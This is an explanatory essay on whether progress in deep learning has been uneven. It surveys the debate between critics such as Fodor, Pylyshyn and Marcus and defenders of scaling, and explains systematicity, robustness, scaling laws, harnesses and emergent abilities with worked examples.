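# Has Progress in Deep Learning Been Uneven? The Dispute over Reasoning, Robustness and Generalisation

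## What uneven progress means

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that uses neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers adjusted by training on examples. Since the early 2010s, these programs have gone from labelling photographs to writing software and proving theorems. Researchers disagree about how even this progress has been. Some hold that networks are improving more slowly, or not at all, at combining what they know in new ways, handling unfamiliar data and working reliably. Others reply that more data, computation and training have so far overcome each supposed limit.

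Two events in November 2026 show the kind of contrast in dispute. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. He had developed it with Claude, Anthropic's language model, and released it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof step by step. The next day the organisations that promote Lean and its library of mathematics certified the proof as correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). On 24 November *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presented a set of deliberately easy questions. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. Several models, from more than one company,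 failed to give the correct answer, which is four.

The comparison is looser than it looks. Alpöge used an internal version of Claude and steered the project towards a promising approach before the model went beyond his own command of some of the mathematics, as International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) relates. Kelly and colleagues put each question to a model in a single exchange, with no expert steering. So these two events alone don't establish that one and the same model proves deep theorems and miscounts mugs. But similar pairs of results turn up elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) sets the gold-medal score of Google's Gemini Deep Think at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad beside a test of reading analogue clocks, on which the best model was right 50.1% of the time and people 90.1%. (Those figures date from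 early 2026 at the latest, and newer models may well read clocks better.)

Such pairs are hard to interpret. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* offered two readings of the Riemann proof. The proof may be a sign that AI is close to superintelligence, or the kind of ability it required may not extend far beyond abstract domains like mathematics and coding. In the second case, models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Which reading is right depends on how far success on one kind of task carries over to another, and discussing that requires some knowledge of how engineers train and test these systems.

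### Training and testing

A network that labels photographs receives the pixels as numbers, combines them using adjustable numbers (the parameters, or weights), passes the results through a series of layers, and produces a score for each possible label. The weights start out random, so the labels are useless at first. During training, the software gives the network a photograph whose label is known, measures the error in the output, and uses calculus to work out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce that error. It then changes every weight slightly in that direction. After a great many of these changes, the labels are mostly right.

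A large enough network can get most of its training photographs right by memorising them, so researchers keep some examples out of training and measure accuracy on this held-out set. If test questions or near copies of them get into the training data, which researchers call contamination, a high score may again reflect memory.

Engineers train a language model on text by the same procedure. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The error on each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that followed. The error is about 0.69 if *p* was one half and about 3.0 if *p* was one in twenty. Because the correct answer is the next token in the text, nobody has to label the data, so engineers can train on enormous amounts of it.

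Nearly all well-known language models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers. In every layer, an operation called attention computes how relevant each earlier token is to the current one, converts those scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes in information from the earlier tokens in those proportions. The final layer gives a probability for each possible next token. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Many current models also turn patches of an image into similar lists of numbers, so a language model can be asked about a picture of mugs.

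One run through a model's layers is a fixed amount of computation, which is too little for some questions. A chain of thought helps by having the model write out intermediate steps before its answer. For 17 × 24, it might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68. Each step becomes part of the input for the next, so the model gets more runs per question and a place to store partial results.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model to write such chains well. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. Stanford HAI describes the version behind DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, as comparing groups of outputs against predefined rules. In the simplest form, if two of eight attempts are correct and earn a reward of 1 each, while the rest earn 0, the average reward is 0.25.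 Training then makes the correct attempts more probable, because they score 0.75 above the average, and the wrong ones less probable, because they score 0.25 below it. If all eight fail, every attempt equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

The method needs answers that a program can check. These are common in mathematics and code but rare in wedding planning, which would fit the more deflationary reading of the Riemann proof. But checkability can't be the whole explanation, because a count of mugs is also very easy to check.

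### Familiar data, unfamiliar data and robustness

In the standard held-out test, training and test examples come from the same pool. The test data are in-distribution, meaning that they are new to the model but of the same kinds and in roughly the same proportions as the training data. Out-of-distribution data differ systematically from the training data. For a speech recogniser trained on recordings of adults, another adult's voice is in-distribution, while a young child's is out-of-distribution. A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it processes in use.

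Familiar and unfamiliar inputs are fairly easy to tell apart in speech recognition. They are much harder to tell apart for a language model trained on a large part of the public web, and much of the dispute results from this difficulty. A question may be worded in a new way but still be of a familiar type. Outsiders usually can't inspect the training data, so when a model succeeds, a sceptic can always suggest that the data contained something similar. The sceptic is sometimes right, but unless they say beforehand what would count as unfamiliar, no result could be evidence against their view.

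Compositional generalisation means handling new combinations of parts or steps that a model has learned in other combinations. For example, a model might have seen many problems on converting miles to kilometres and many on working out average speeds, and then face one that needs both. This kind of generalisation matters a lot here because each step is familiar, so a failure is hard to put down to missing knowledge.

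"Robustness" covers at least three properties.

- Robustness to natural changes means that accuracy holds up when the data drift by accident: a driving system trained in sunshine still recognises pedestrians in fog.
- Robustness to an adversary means that accuracy holds up when somebody picks the input in order to cause an error, as when a fraudster alters a few pixels of a scanned cheque so that the software reads a 1 as a 7.
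- Consistency means that a model gives the right answer every time, including when a user asks the same question again or rephrases it: a model that counts the mugs correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday lacks it.

A model can improve on one of these without improving on the others. An adversary searches for a network's weak points, while fog hits them only by chance, so a model can be right on 99 out of 100 foggy pictures and still be easy to fool. A model can also be inconsistent when the input stays the same, because the software usually picks each token partly at random.

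### Level, pace and ceiling

People who call progress uneven may be making any of three claims, and the debate often runs them together.

The mildest claim of uneven progress is that models are better today at some things than at others. A stronger claim is that some abilities improve more slowly than others. The strongest is that the present method can't raise at least one ability past a certain level, however much data and computation engineers use. The invented scores below show how the first claim can be true while the other two are false.

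| Invented scores (% correct) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proving theorems | 60 | 75 | 90 |
| Counting objects in pictures | 30 | 45 | 60 |

The models score 30 points lower on counting than on proving every year, so the levels differ, but both skills improve at the same pace of 15 points a year. Counting is two years behind, with its score in year 3 matching the score for proving in year 1. If the same method later takes counting to 100%, then there was no ceiling either, and anyone who inferred one from the 30-point gap in year 1 was wrong.

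Slightly different scores in the table would change the conclusion. If the counting scores had been 30, 35 and 40, the claim about pace would be true and the claim about a ceiling would still be open. If they had been 30, 40 and 40, a ceiling would start to look plausible, though a single year without gains could also mean that developers were working on something else or that the test's answer key contains mistakes.

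The choice of scale also matters, even for the original numbers. Theorem-proving errors fell fourfold, from 40 per hundred to 10, while counting errors fell only from 70 to 40. Someone who cares about mistakes could fairly say that counting improved more slowly. Measuring how many years one skill trails another avoids this particular problem, because the lag is the same on either scale.

The claims also need different evidence. One round of testing can settle a difference in level, but showing a difference in pace takes repeated measurements on comparable tests. Scores alone cannot establish a ceiling, because the next model might do better. Establishing one takes an argument about how the method works and why its progress must stop, but a single success by the same method beyond the alleged limit refutes the claim that the ceiling exists.

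People disagree about what counts as "the same method". Someone who said in 2020 that next-token prediction would never yield reliable multi-step reasoning could claim to have been right, because reasoning models came from adding reinforcement learning to it. A defender of scaling would count the same development as more training of the same kind of network. Both descriptions are accurate, so a claim that a method has a ceiling means little until the person making it says which changes would make it a different method.

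### The word "jagged" and the human baseline

The observation is older than deep learning. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, trace it to Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. He noted in 1988 that machines could be superhuman at some tasks and struggle with others that seem basic. He found that high-level reasoning took relatively little computation compared with low-level perception, a pattern that the mug and clock examples fit rather well.

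The term "jagged" came later, in a 2023 study of knowledge workers by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues. They used "jagged frontier" for the line between the tasks that AI could and couldn't take over, which, as Morris and colleagues summarise the study, did not follow what people find difficult. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, one of the founders of OpenAI, popularised "jagged intelligence", which applies the adjective to the model itself. Both phrases describe levels of ability at one moment, not the pace of progress or its ceiling.

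They also presuppose a standard of comparison. Morris and colleagues call jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept": people are uneven too, and a model with the same peaks and valleys as the human average would count as smooth. To measure the mismatch they take a model's score on a task, subtract the human mean and divide by the human standard deviation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model of 2025, scored 13.2 on the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school pupils, where the human mean was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5. That puts it 1.99 standard deviations above the human baseline. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, it solved 41% against a human mean of 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, which is 1.02 standard deviations below. (They go on to condense such profiles into a single "jaggedness index".)

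How uneven a model looks depends heavily on whose average it is compared with. The people who sit the AIME are unusually good at mathematics. Against a random sample of adults, the model's lead would presumably grow and its profile would look more jagged, even though the model hadn't changed. If the baseline were a pocket calculator, people would look uneven, since they can write a novel but can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads. A comparison with people is still the useful one for deciding where to trust a model, because users expect anything that can do a hard task to manage an easy one. It is weaker evidence of a defect in neural networks, because "easy" here means easy for someone with human eyes and a human upbringing.

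### Where the positions part

Nearly everyone in the debate accepts that models are better at some tasks than others, but there are three main positions on whether the gaps will close. Critics of neural networks as reasoners hold that the networks rely on patterns in their training data without reliably learning the general rules behind them, so scale alone won't remove the failures. Defenders of scaling hold that the failures reflect only the current state of the models, and that more data, computation and training will close the gaps one after another. A third group expects models to keep improving but remain uneven, so that a rising average is a poor guide to how they perform on their weakest tasks.

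They part on these questions:

- Can networks combine steps they know in ways they have not seen, and do they still manage it when the chain of steps grows long?
- Does reinforcement learning on checkable problems give a model new reasoning ability, or does it make more dependable an ability that the model already had?
- How well do models pick up a kind of task that nobody trained them on?
- Has accuracy under accidental changes in the data kept up with accuracy on familiar data, and has resistance to deliberate attack?
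- Are models becoming consistent as fast as they are becoming capable?
- How much of the measured progress, and of the measured unevenness, comes from the tests themselves?

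## The case that neural networks do not reason systematically

The oldest argument for this view dates from 1988, when neural networks were tiny and the question was whether the human mind is one. Some psychologists, known as connectionists, thought that it was. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, replied that thinking has to work on symbols, much as a computer program does. (Jerry Fodor was a philosopher and Zenon Pylyshyn a cognitive scientist.)

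They rested their case on a property they called systematicity. A tourist with a phrase book can learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers are never in that position. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John", and Fodor and Pylyshyn held that the same goes for thoughts. The argument then runs as follows:

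1. Whoever can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. If thoughts consist of reusable parts, the explanation is easy. Both thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement, and a mind that has the parts and the rule for arranging them has both thoughts.
4. The states of a connectionist network have no such parts. One unit might stand for "John as lover" and another for "John as loved", with no more connection between them than either has to "has a handle". A network with both thoughts has them only because somebody happened to wire or train it that way.
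5. So the mind, at the level of thoughts, is not a connectionist network.

Fodor and Pylyshyn objected to treating the network itself as the explanation of thought. But they allowed that a network can compute almost any mapping from inputs to outputs, and that the brain's network might be the hardware on which a symbol system runs.

Paul Smolensky, a connectionist, answered that a network's states can have structure without containing symbols. In the scheme he published in 1990, "John", "the girl", "lover" and "loved" are each a list of numbers. To represent John as the lover, the network multiplies every number in John's list by every number in the lover's list, which gives a grid. It does the same for the girl as the loved one, then adds the two grids. Suppose the lists for John and for lover are both (1, 0), and those for the girl and for loved are both (0, 1). "John loves the girl" becomes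 the grid with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and "the girl loves John" becomes the grid with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Multiplying either grid by the list for "lover" gives back the list for the person who loves. A network that represents one thought this way already has the lists and operations it needs to represent the other.

Smolensky conceded that thought has structure, that connectionists must explain it, and that symbols describe thinking fairly well at a coarse level. Fodor, by now writing with Brian McLaughlin, conceded that somebody could build a network that could think both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John", or neither. They objected that the same kind of network could just as well have one thought without the other, so the design doesn't guarantee systematicity. But this objection seems to apply to symbol systems too. A programmer can write one with a special rule for "John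 loves the girl" and none for the reverse, so symbols guarantee systematicity only if the rules are general.

The exchange never reached a clear result. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) found it generally unclear whether the network models proposed since 1988 met the challenge. *Systematicity redux* describes a dilemma for connectionists: a network that fails to explain systematicity is inadequate as a theory of the mind, and one that explains it by implementing a symbol system is no alternative to symbols. This makes the argument a poor guide to what engineers can build. A network that passed every test of systematicity would not refute it, and a network that had learned to implement a symbol system would still satisfy someone who only wants a machine that reasons.

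### Marcus's appraisal of deep learning

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and emeritus professor at New York University, has questioned whether training produces general rules. In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) recalls experiments from 1997 in which he trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, with one unit per digit. He trained them only on even numbers. The networks copied those and some even numbers they had not seen, but failed on every odd number, turning 15 into 14, for example. Even numbers in binary end in 0, so the correct value for the last output unit was "off" in every training example, and the networks never learned to switch it on. Adding more units and layers didn't help. A person who sees 2 become 2 and 12 become 12 concludes that the output always equals the input.

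Marcus took this as an example of a general problem, that networks do well on inputs close to their training examples but fail on more distant ones. The result doesn't apply directly to current models, because transformers use the same weights at every position in a text, which makes copying far easier. He acknowledged something similar about image networks, whose design lets them recognise an object anywhere in a picture.

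Marcus's appraisal made ten charges against deep learning, the first being that it needs too much data. People who are told once that a "schmister" is a sister aged between 10 and 21 can immediately say whether they have any. Deep learning, Marcus wrote, lacked a mechanism for learning an abstraction from a verbal definition. That is no longer true, because a chatbot can apply such a definition from a single line of text. Part of the charge still stands, because training a chatbot takes vastly more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

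He also argued that networks transfer what they learn only shallowly. Researchers at the company Vicarious found that a system trained on the video game Breakout failed when they moved the paddle up or put a wall in the middle of the screen. When Robin Jia and Percy Liang inserted distracting sentences into the passages of a reading comprehension test, the mean accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%.

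Two more charges concerned language. Most networks of the time treated a sentence as a flat sequence of words. In a sentence such as "the teenager who crossed the Atlantic set a record", the words just before "set a record" are "the Atlantic", but it was the teenager who set it. Marcus expected trouble wherever this kind of nesting matters, and cited Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni's finding that the text networks of 2017 failed badly at new combinations of familiar parts. He thought networks were weak at open-ended inference for a related reason. A system that misses the difference between "John promised Mary to leave" and "John promised to leave Mary" can't work out who is leaving whom. (The other six charges were opacity, poor use of prior knowledge, confusion of causation with correlation, dependence on a stable world, untrustworthy answers and difficulty of engineering.)

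Nine of the ten headings contain the words "thus far", so the charges describe the state of neural networks in 2018. But Marcus also concluded that he saw no general solution within deep learning to the problem of generalising beyond the training examples. He inferred that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can solve unfamiliar problems as flexibly as a person, would need something in addition to deep learning.

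Marcus proposed hybrid systems, now usually called neurosymbolic. Symbolic rules can be general. The equation *f = ma* gives the right force for any mass and acceleration, including values nobody has tried, and a line of ordinary computer code is general in the same way. Symbolic programs had often proved brittle, but networks could supply what they lacked. Marcus therefore suggested joining deep learning, "which excels at perceptual classification", to symbolic systems for inference and abstraction. That division of labour matters for judging whether later events proved him right.

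### Scores, concepts and the limits of text

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, asks what a high test score shows. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, she notes that people who are skilled at one task are often skilled at similar tasks. An examiner relies on this when testing a lawyer with a few dozen questions. A system that can answer a question correctly in one wording but get it wrong in another is in effect failing to reason systematically, so its score does not support the same inference.

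A network can also score well for the wrong reasons. Mitchell describes one that classified photographs of skin lesions very accurately, partly by treating a ruler as a sign of cancer, since doctors' photographs of malignant lesions often included one. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended and much worse on later ones. Mitchell wants AI researchers to adopt the controls that psychologists use with babies and animals, who also can't explain how they reached an answer.

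None of this shows a permanent limit on what neural networks can do, and a model that passed well-controlled tests would answer most of these objections. Mitchell, however, suggests a deeper cause. People learn by acting on the world and caring about the results, while a language model learns by predicting text, so any internal model of the world it acquires is unlike a human one. She may be right, but a system could represent the world differently from humans and still reason correctly about it. The unpredictable errors of language models are better evidence for her view than the way they are trained.

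Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, accepts neural networks but objects to training them on text alone. In 2022, he and the philosopher Jacob Browning claimed that "a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence". LeCun also argues that errors accumulate as a model generates one token after another. He has long favoured another form of deep learning, in which networks train on data such as video and each frame tests a prediction about what comes next. The claim about language alone has become hard to test, because many leading models now also process images and learn from rewards assigned by programs that check their answers.

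In January 2026 LeCun joined a company working on reasoning and world models, which are internal models of how an environment behaves. In *Yann LeCun, longtime critic of neurosymbolic approaches, changes teams*, Marcus wrote that LeCun's "180 is now complete". Marcus was interpreting a company announcement, and he said only that the firm "sounds like" a neurosymbolic one. World models need not contain symbols, and LeCun wanted them well before the move.

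### The record of the predictions

Critics and enthusiasts have both made predictions that can be checked. The table's verdicts on Elon Musk and Aidan McLau come from *2025 in AI predictions*. For the Marcus–Brundage tasks, it uses the grade Marcus gives himself in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*. Back-propagation is the calculus step in training.

| Who and when | Prediction | Outcome by early December 2026 |
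| --- | --- | --- |
| Marcus, 2012 | Deep learning will probably struggle with abstract ideas such as "sibling", and has no obvious way to perform logical inferences | Wrong about "sibling"; on inference, models help to prove theorems but still make elementary mistakes |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2017 | AI will probably need entirely new methods in place of back-propagation | Wrong so far |
| Marcus, 2018 and 2022 | Deep learning is approaching a wall (2018), then hitting one (2022) | Wrong if it meant that progress would stop; disputed if it meant that size alone would not be enough |
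| Musk, for 2025 | AI will probably be smarter than any single human | Mostly false |
| McLau, for 2025 | 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series reasoning models solves a Millennium Prize problem | False; the Claude-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems, came almost eleven months after the deadline |
| Marcus, for 2025 | No single system will solve more than four of the Marcus–Brundage tasks | Right, by his own grading |
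| Marcus, for 2026 and 2027 | No AGI | Open |

The Marcus–Brundage tasks come from a bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI systems can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks range from following the plot of a new film to writing books of Pulitzer quality.

Marcus counts sixteen of his seventeen high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct, but his summary of them includes claims about profits and competition, which are irrelevant to whether networks reason. In several others, he predicts that something will not happen within the year, and anyone who predicts each year that AGI won't arrive the next year will be right until it does. *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, by davegoldblatt, covers 2,218 claims from Marcus's posts between 2022 and 2026, but an overall total can't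 show whether he was right about the few that are central to the dispute.

Marcus's target has narrowed since 2018, when he criticised deep learning as a whole. By February 2025, Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, was arguing that "pure scaling" had failed to produce AGI. This claim is much easier to defend, and many specialists held a similar view. In a survey of 475 specialists by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in March 2025, 76% thought it unlikely that scaling current approaches would lead to AGI. But the narrower claim leaves room for networks to improve greatly through new kinds of training, as happened with reasoning models.

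His complaint about reliability has held up better. Eight years after Jia and Liang tested models with distracting sentences, Mitchell cited Apple research in which models got an arithmetic problem about kiwis wrong because it mentioned that five of them were rather small. Marcus, in *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed*, cites a 2026 review from Caltech and Stanford that catalogues many kinds of reasoning failure. A catalogue like this can't show whether the failures are becoming rarer.

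### Who gets the credit for tools and code?

Marcus now holds that the industry has adopted his remedy without saying so. Infobae's *"La gran mentira" de la IA* (2026) reports an interview of 7 November 2026 in which he said that companies have been surrounding their models with conventional programming since late 2023. "Everyone does it now, but nobody wants to admit it," he said. This surrounding software, called a harness, passes information to the model, runs the tools it requests and stores its notes. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the harness of Claude Code, its programming assistant. The harness had more than 500,000 lines of code, and researchers in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4% of the code was infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model requests an action and the program carries it out.

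Lines of code are a poor measure of where the reasoning happens. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in July that his team deletes instructions and code with each new model. Apart from the visual interface, he said, nearly everything left is security, permissions and automatic checks. (Nor is the practice much of a secret, as Infobae points out, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both published articles on harnesses.)

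An example from OpenAI supports Marcus better. In August 2024 the company wanted a model whose answers always followed an exact format. Training alone got the model to 93% on OpenAI's test, and it reached 100% only when engineers added a programmed rule that prevented it from breaking the format. This illustrates, at a very small scale, Fodor and Pylyshyn's point that training can make correct behaviour common without guaranteeing it.

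Hybrids can also do well at planning. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus reports a Tufts University test using the Tower of Hanoi. Apple researchers had earlier found that reasoning models broke down on larger versions of this puzzle. With three blocks, a hybrid of a neural network and a symbolic planner succeeded in 95% of attempts, against 34% for the best purely neural robot-control model. With four blocks, which the hybrid had not seen before, it succeeded in 78%, while the neural models failed every time. But the puzzle's few fixed rules suit a symbolic planner well, and the neural models were built to control robots, so the gap may be much smaller for a leading language model that can write its own planning program.

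In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger tested a symbolic program without neural networks. It solved 13.33% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, at $0.000035 each. It scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard when combined with the neural system that had won the previous year's contest. They present the result as evidence that symbolic and neural approaches work better together, and don't recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

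ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of games that the models have not seen before, allows a rough comparison of what the model and the harness contribute to the scores of leading models. The ARC Prize foundation scores each model once with a minimal harness, the same for all, and once with a harness adapted to the memory features that the model's developer designed. In November 2026 the adapted harness raised Claude Fable 5.2 from 79.3% to 97.7%, a gain of 18 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from 63.9% to 99.1%, a gain of 35 points, according to Infobae. Better models produced a larger gain, as the best score by any model with the minimal harness rose from 0.5% in March to 81.2% in November. The adapted harness improved scores through memory features, which are quite different from the symbolic inference that Marcus proposed in 2018.

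The models do use symbols, however. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize reported that the model kept compact symbolic notes on each game, recording the positions of objects and what each control did. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this "*extraordinarily* vindicating". He added that nobody knew how robust the ability was, and that he expected the model to do best where answers can be verified. He also rejected the claim by Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that Astra was AGI. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports his objection that such announcements confuse the debate when nobody first defines AGI.

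The notes support only half of what Marcus proposed. In 2018 he suggested that the network handle perception and a symbolic program handle inference. With Astra, according to ARC Prize, the model itself decides what to record and how to write it down. Similarly, when a model answers a question by writing and running a short program, the computer does the symbolic work of executing it exactly, but the network has already done the harder job of deciding what the program should be. In the Riemann proof, too, Lean verified the argument, but Claude, steered by Alpöge, produced much of the mathematics. Marcus was right that symbols would be useful, but he seems to have underestimated how much of the abstract work a network could learn to do with them.

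Marcus isn't satisfied with the current hybrids. In the November interview he called the additions "patches" and said that "we have to start from scratch". It is hard to argue that these systems vindicate the neurosymbolic programme when they succeed but are mere patches when they fail. A fairer test would give successive models the same unfamiliar problems with and without the ability to run code. If the gap between the two scores shrank with each generation, while both scores stayed below 100%, training would be reducing the need for code. If the gap stayed wide, Marcus would have good evidence that networks need the symbolic half.

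## The case that scale closes the gaps

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), one of the founders of reinforcement learning, read the history of AI as a warning against remedies like the one Marcus proposed. He saw the same pattern in several fields. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first. Then the gains level off, and a rival overtakes them with a general method and far more computation. Many chess researchers tried to capture what people understand about the game, but the system that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on searching enormous numbers of moves. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge about words and the human vocal tract. Sutton concluded that researchers should rely on search and learning, the two methods that seem to keep improving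 as computation gets cheaper.

The fact that a few fields turned out this way doesn't prove that the next one will. Some built-in knowledge also survived. Vision networks still use convolution, which applies the same pattern detector across the whole picture, because engineers know that a cat looks the same wherever it appears. So the lesson favours building in little knowledge rather than none. It also leaves open which general method to scale. In September 2025 Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he expected language models, which depend heavily on human writing, to lose out to systems that learn from their own experience.

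### What the scaling laws predict

For language models, the case began with the measurements in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and tracked the loss, which is the average of −log *p* over held-out text. With enough data, each doubling of the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95. More data and more computation brought similarly regular gains, and the loss showed no sign of departing from these trends at the upper end. Making a network deeper or wider without adding parameters hardly affected the loss.

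Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted a single formula to size and data together:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

- *L* is the loss at the end of training.
- *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens.
- *E* is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, since nobody can know for certain which word a writer will choose next.
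- *A*/*N*^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size. *A* sets how large this term is, and α sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows.
- *B*/*D*^β is the extra loss from limited training data, with *B* and β playing the same roles.

The published constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a chart and found that the fitted formula didn't match them. One of Hoffmann's co-authors confirmed that the fitting software had stopped too early. The corrected values are *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, α = 0.3478, *B* = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

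With these constants, the formula can compare two models from Google's DeepMind that took roughly the same amount of computation to train.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters (*N*) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (*D*) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Loss from limited size | 0.0503 | 0.0815 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.1321 | 0.0752 |
| Predicted total, including *E* | 1.9996 | 1.9739 |

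Gopher was too big for the amount of text it learned from. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to spend most of any extra computation on larger models, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and data should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. They built Chinchilla to test this, and it beat Gopher on a large range of tasks. (Many developers now go far beyond 20 tokens, because a small model with long training is cheaper to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains.)

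The formula predicts the average error on text similar to the training text, not scores on particular tasks such as arithmetic or counting mugs. The predicted losses of Gopher and Chinchilla differ by less than 0.03, yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, over seven points better than Gopher. No one could have used the formula to predict a gain of seven points rather than one or twenty. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that even the formula's predictions of average error became less accurate the further they went beyond the amount of computation used in the fitted runs.

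Kaplan and colleagues trained their models on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, then also tested them on books and Wikipedia. As the loss on web pages fell, the loss on the other texts fell with it but stayed higher by a roughly constant amount. This supports the scaling view that models improve on unfamiliar text as they improve on familiar text, but not that scale closes the gap between the two. Books are also only mildly unfamiliar to a model trained on the web.

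### Why better prediction might require reasoning

A lower average error would be of limited interest if models could achieve it by memorising more phrases. *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, argues that they can't do so indefinitely, because people's writing depends on logic, cause and effect, and facts about the world. A model learns the easy regularities first, such as which letters are common and how to spell, and these account for most of the early progress. The remaining errors are increasingly in places where prediction requires understanding. For example, a model that expects ice cream in a freezer to melt will assign too low a probability to the word "freeze".

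These errors barely affect the average. Gwern estimates that always getting "he" and "she" right, rather than guessing at random, would improve a model by less than 0.02 bits per character. At the time, he put the gap between good models and people at more than 0.4 bits per character, and argued that most of what we call intelligence lies in that gap.

Memorising also becomes an inefficient way to reduce errors. A table of answers for adding two six-digit numbers would have 810 billion entries, while the rule for carrying digits is short. Gwern expects training on enough varied examples to favour the rule. If he is right, the network in Marcus's 1997 experiment failed on odd numbers because its training was too narrow, not because networks can't learn rules.

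Gwern himself had doubts about the argument. A perfect predictor of human text would have to reason, but it doesn't follow that an affordable model will get close enough to perfection. Such a model might need more text than exists, or keep improving on surface details without learning to reason. The argument therefore suggests that reasoning will appear at some level of loss, but it doesn't identify that level.

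### From smooth averages to uneven skills

Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a single mistake makes the final answer wrong. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and mistakes are independent, it gets the final answer right with probability *p*²⁰. The table compares this with a problem of five steps.

| Accuracy per step | Five-step answers correct | 20-step answers correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
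| 0.80 | 33% | 1% |
| 0.90 | 59% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 36% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% |

Between the first two models, scores rise 11 points on long problems and 26 on short ones. Between the last two, they rise 46 points on long problems and 18 on short ones. Someone who tested only the first two models would conclude that performance on long problems was improving more slowly. The underlying skill is the same throughout, so uneven results needn't mean that the model has two abilities, one of which has stopped improving.

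This calculation is central to a dispute about sudden jumps in ability. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. On a test of short sums, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then improved sharply. Another of the paper's many examples is Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance at 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI's researchers suggested that the design of the network might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the redesign they had proposed. This is probably the clearest early example of scale overcoming a limit that had been attributed to design.

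In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, blamed many of the jumps on the scoring. Over 92% of the claimed cases in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, came from two all-or-nothing measures, one requiring an exact match and the other giving credit only if the right option had the highest probability. They rescored GPT-3's sums by the number of wrong digits, and the jump became a smooth improvement. They also generated more test questions, which showed that the small models were already above chance. (A model that gets one sum in a thousand right will usually score zero on a test of a hundred.)

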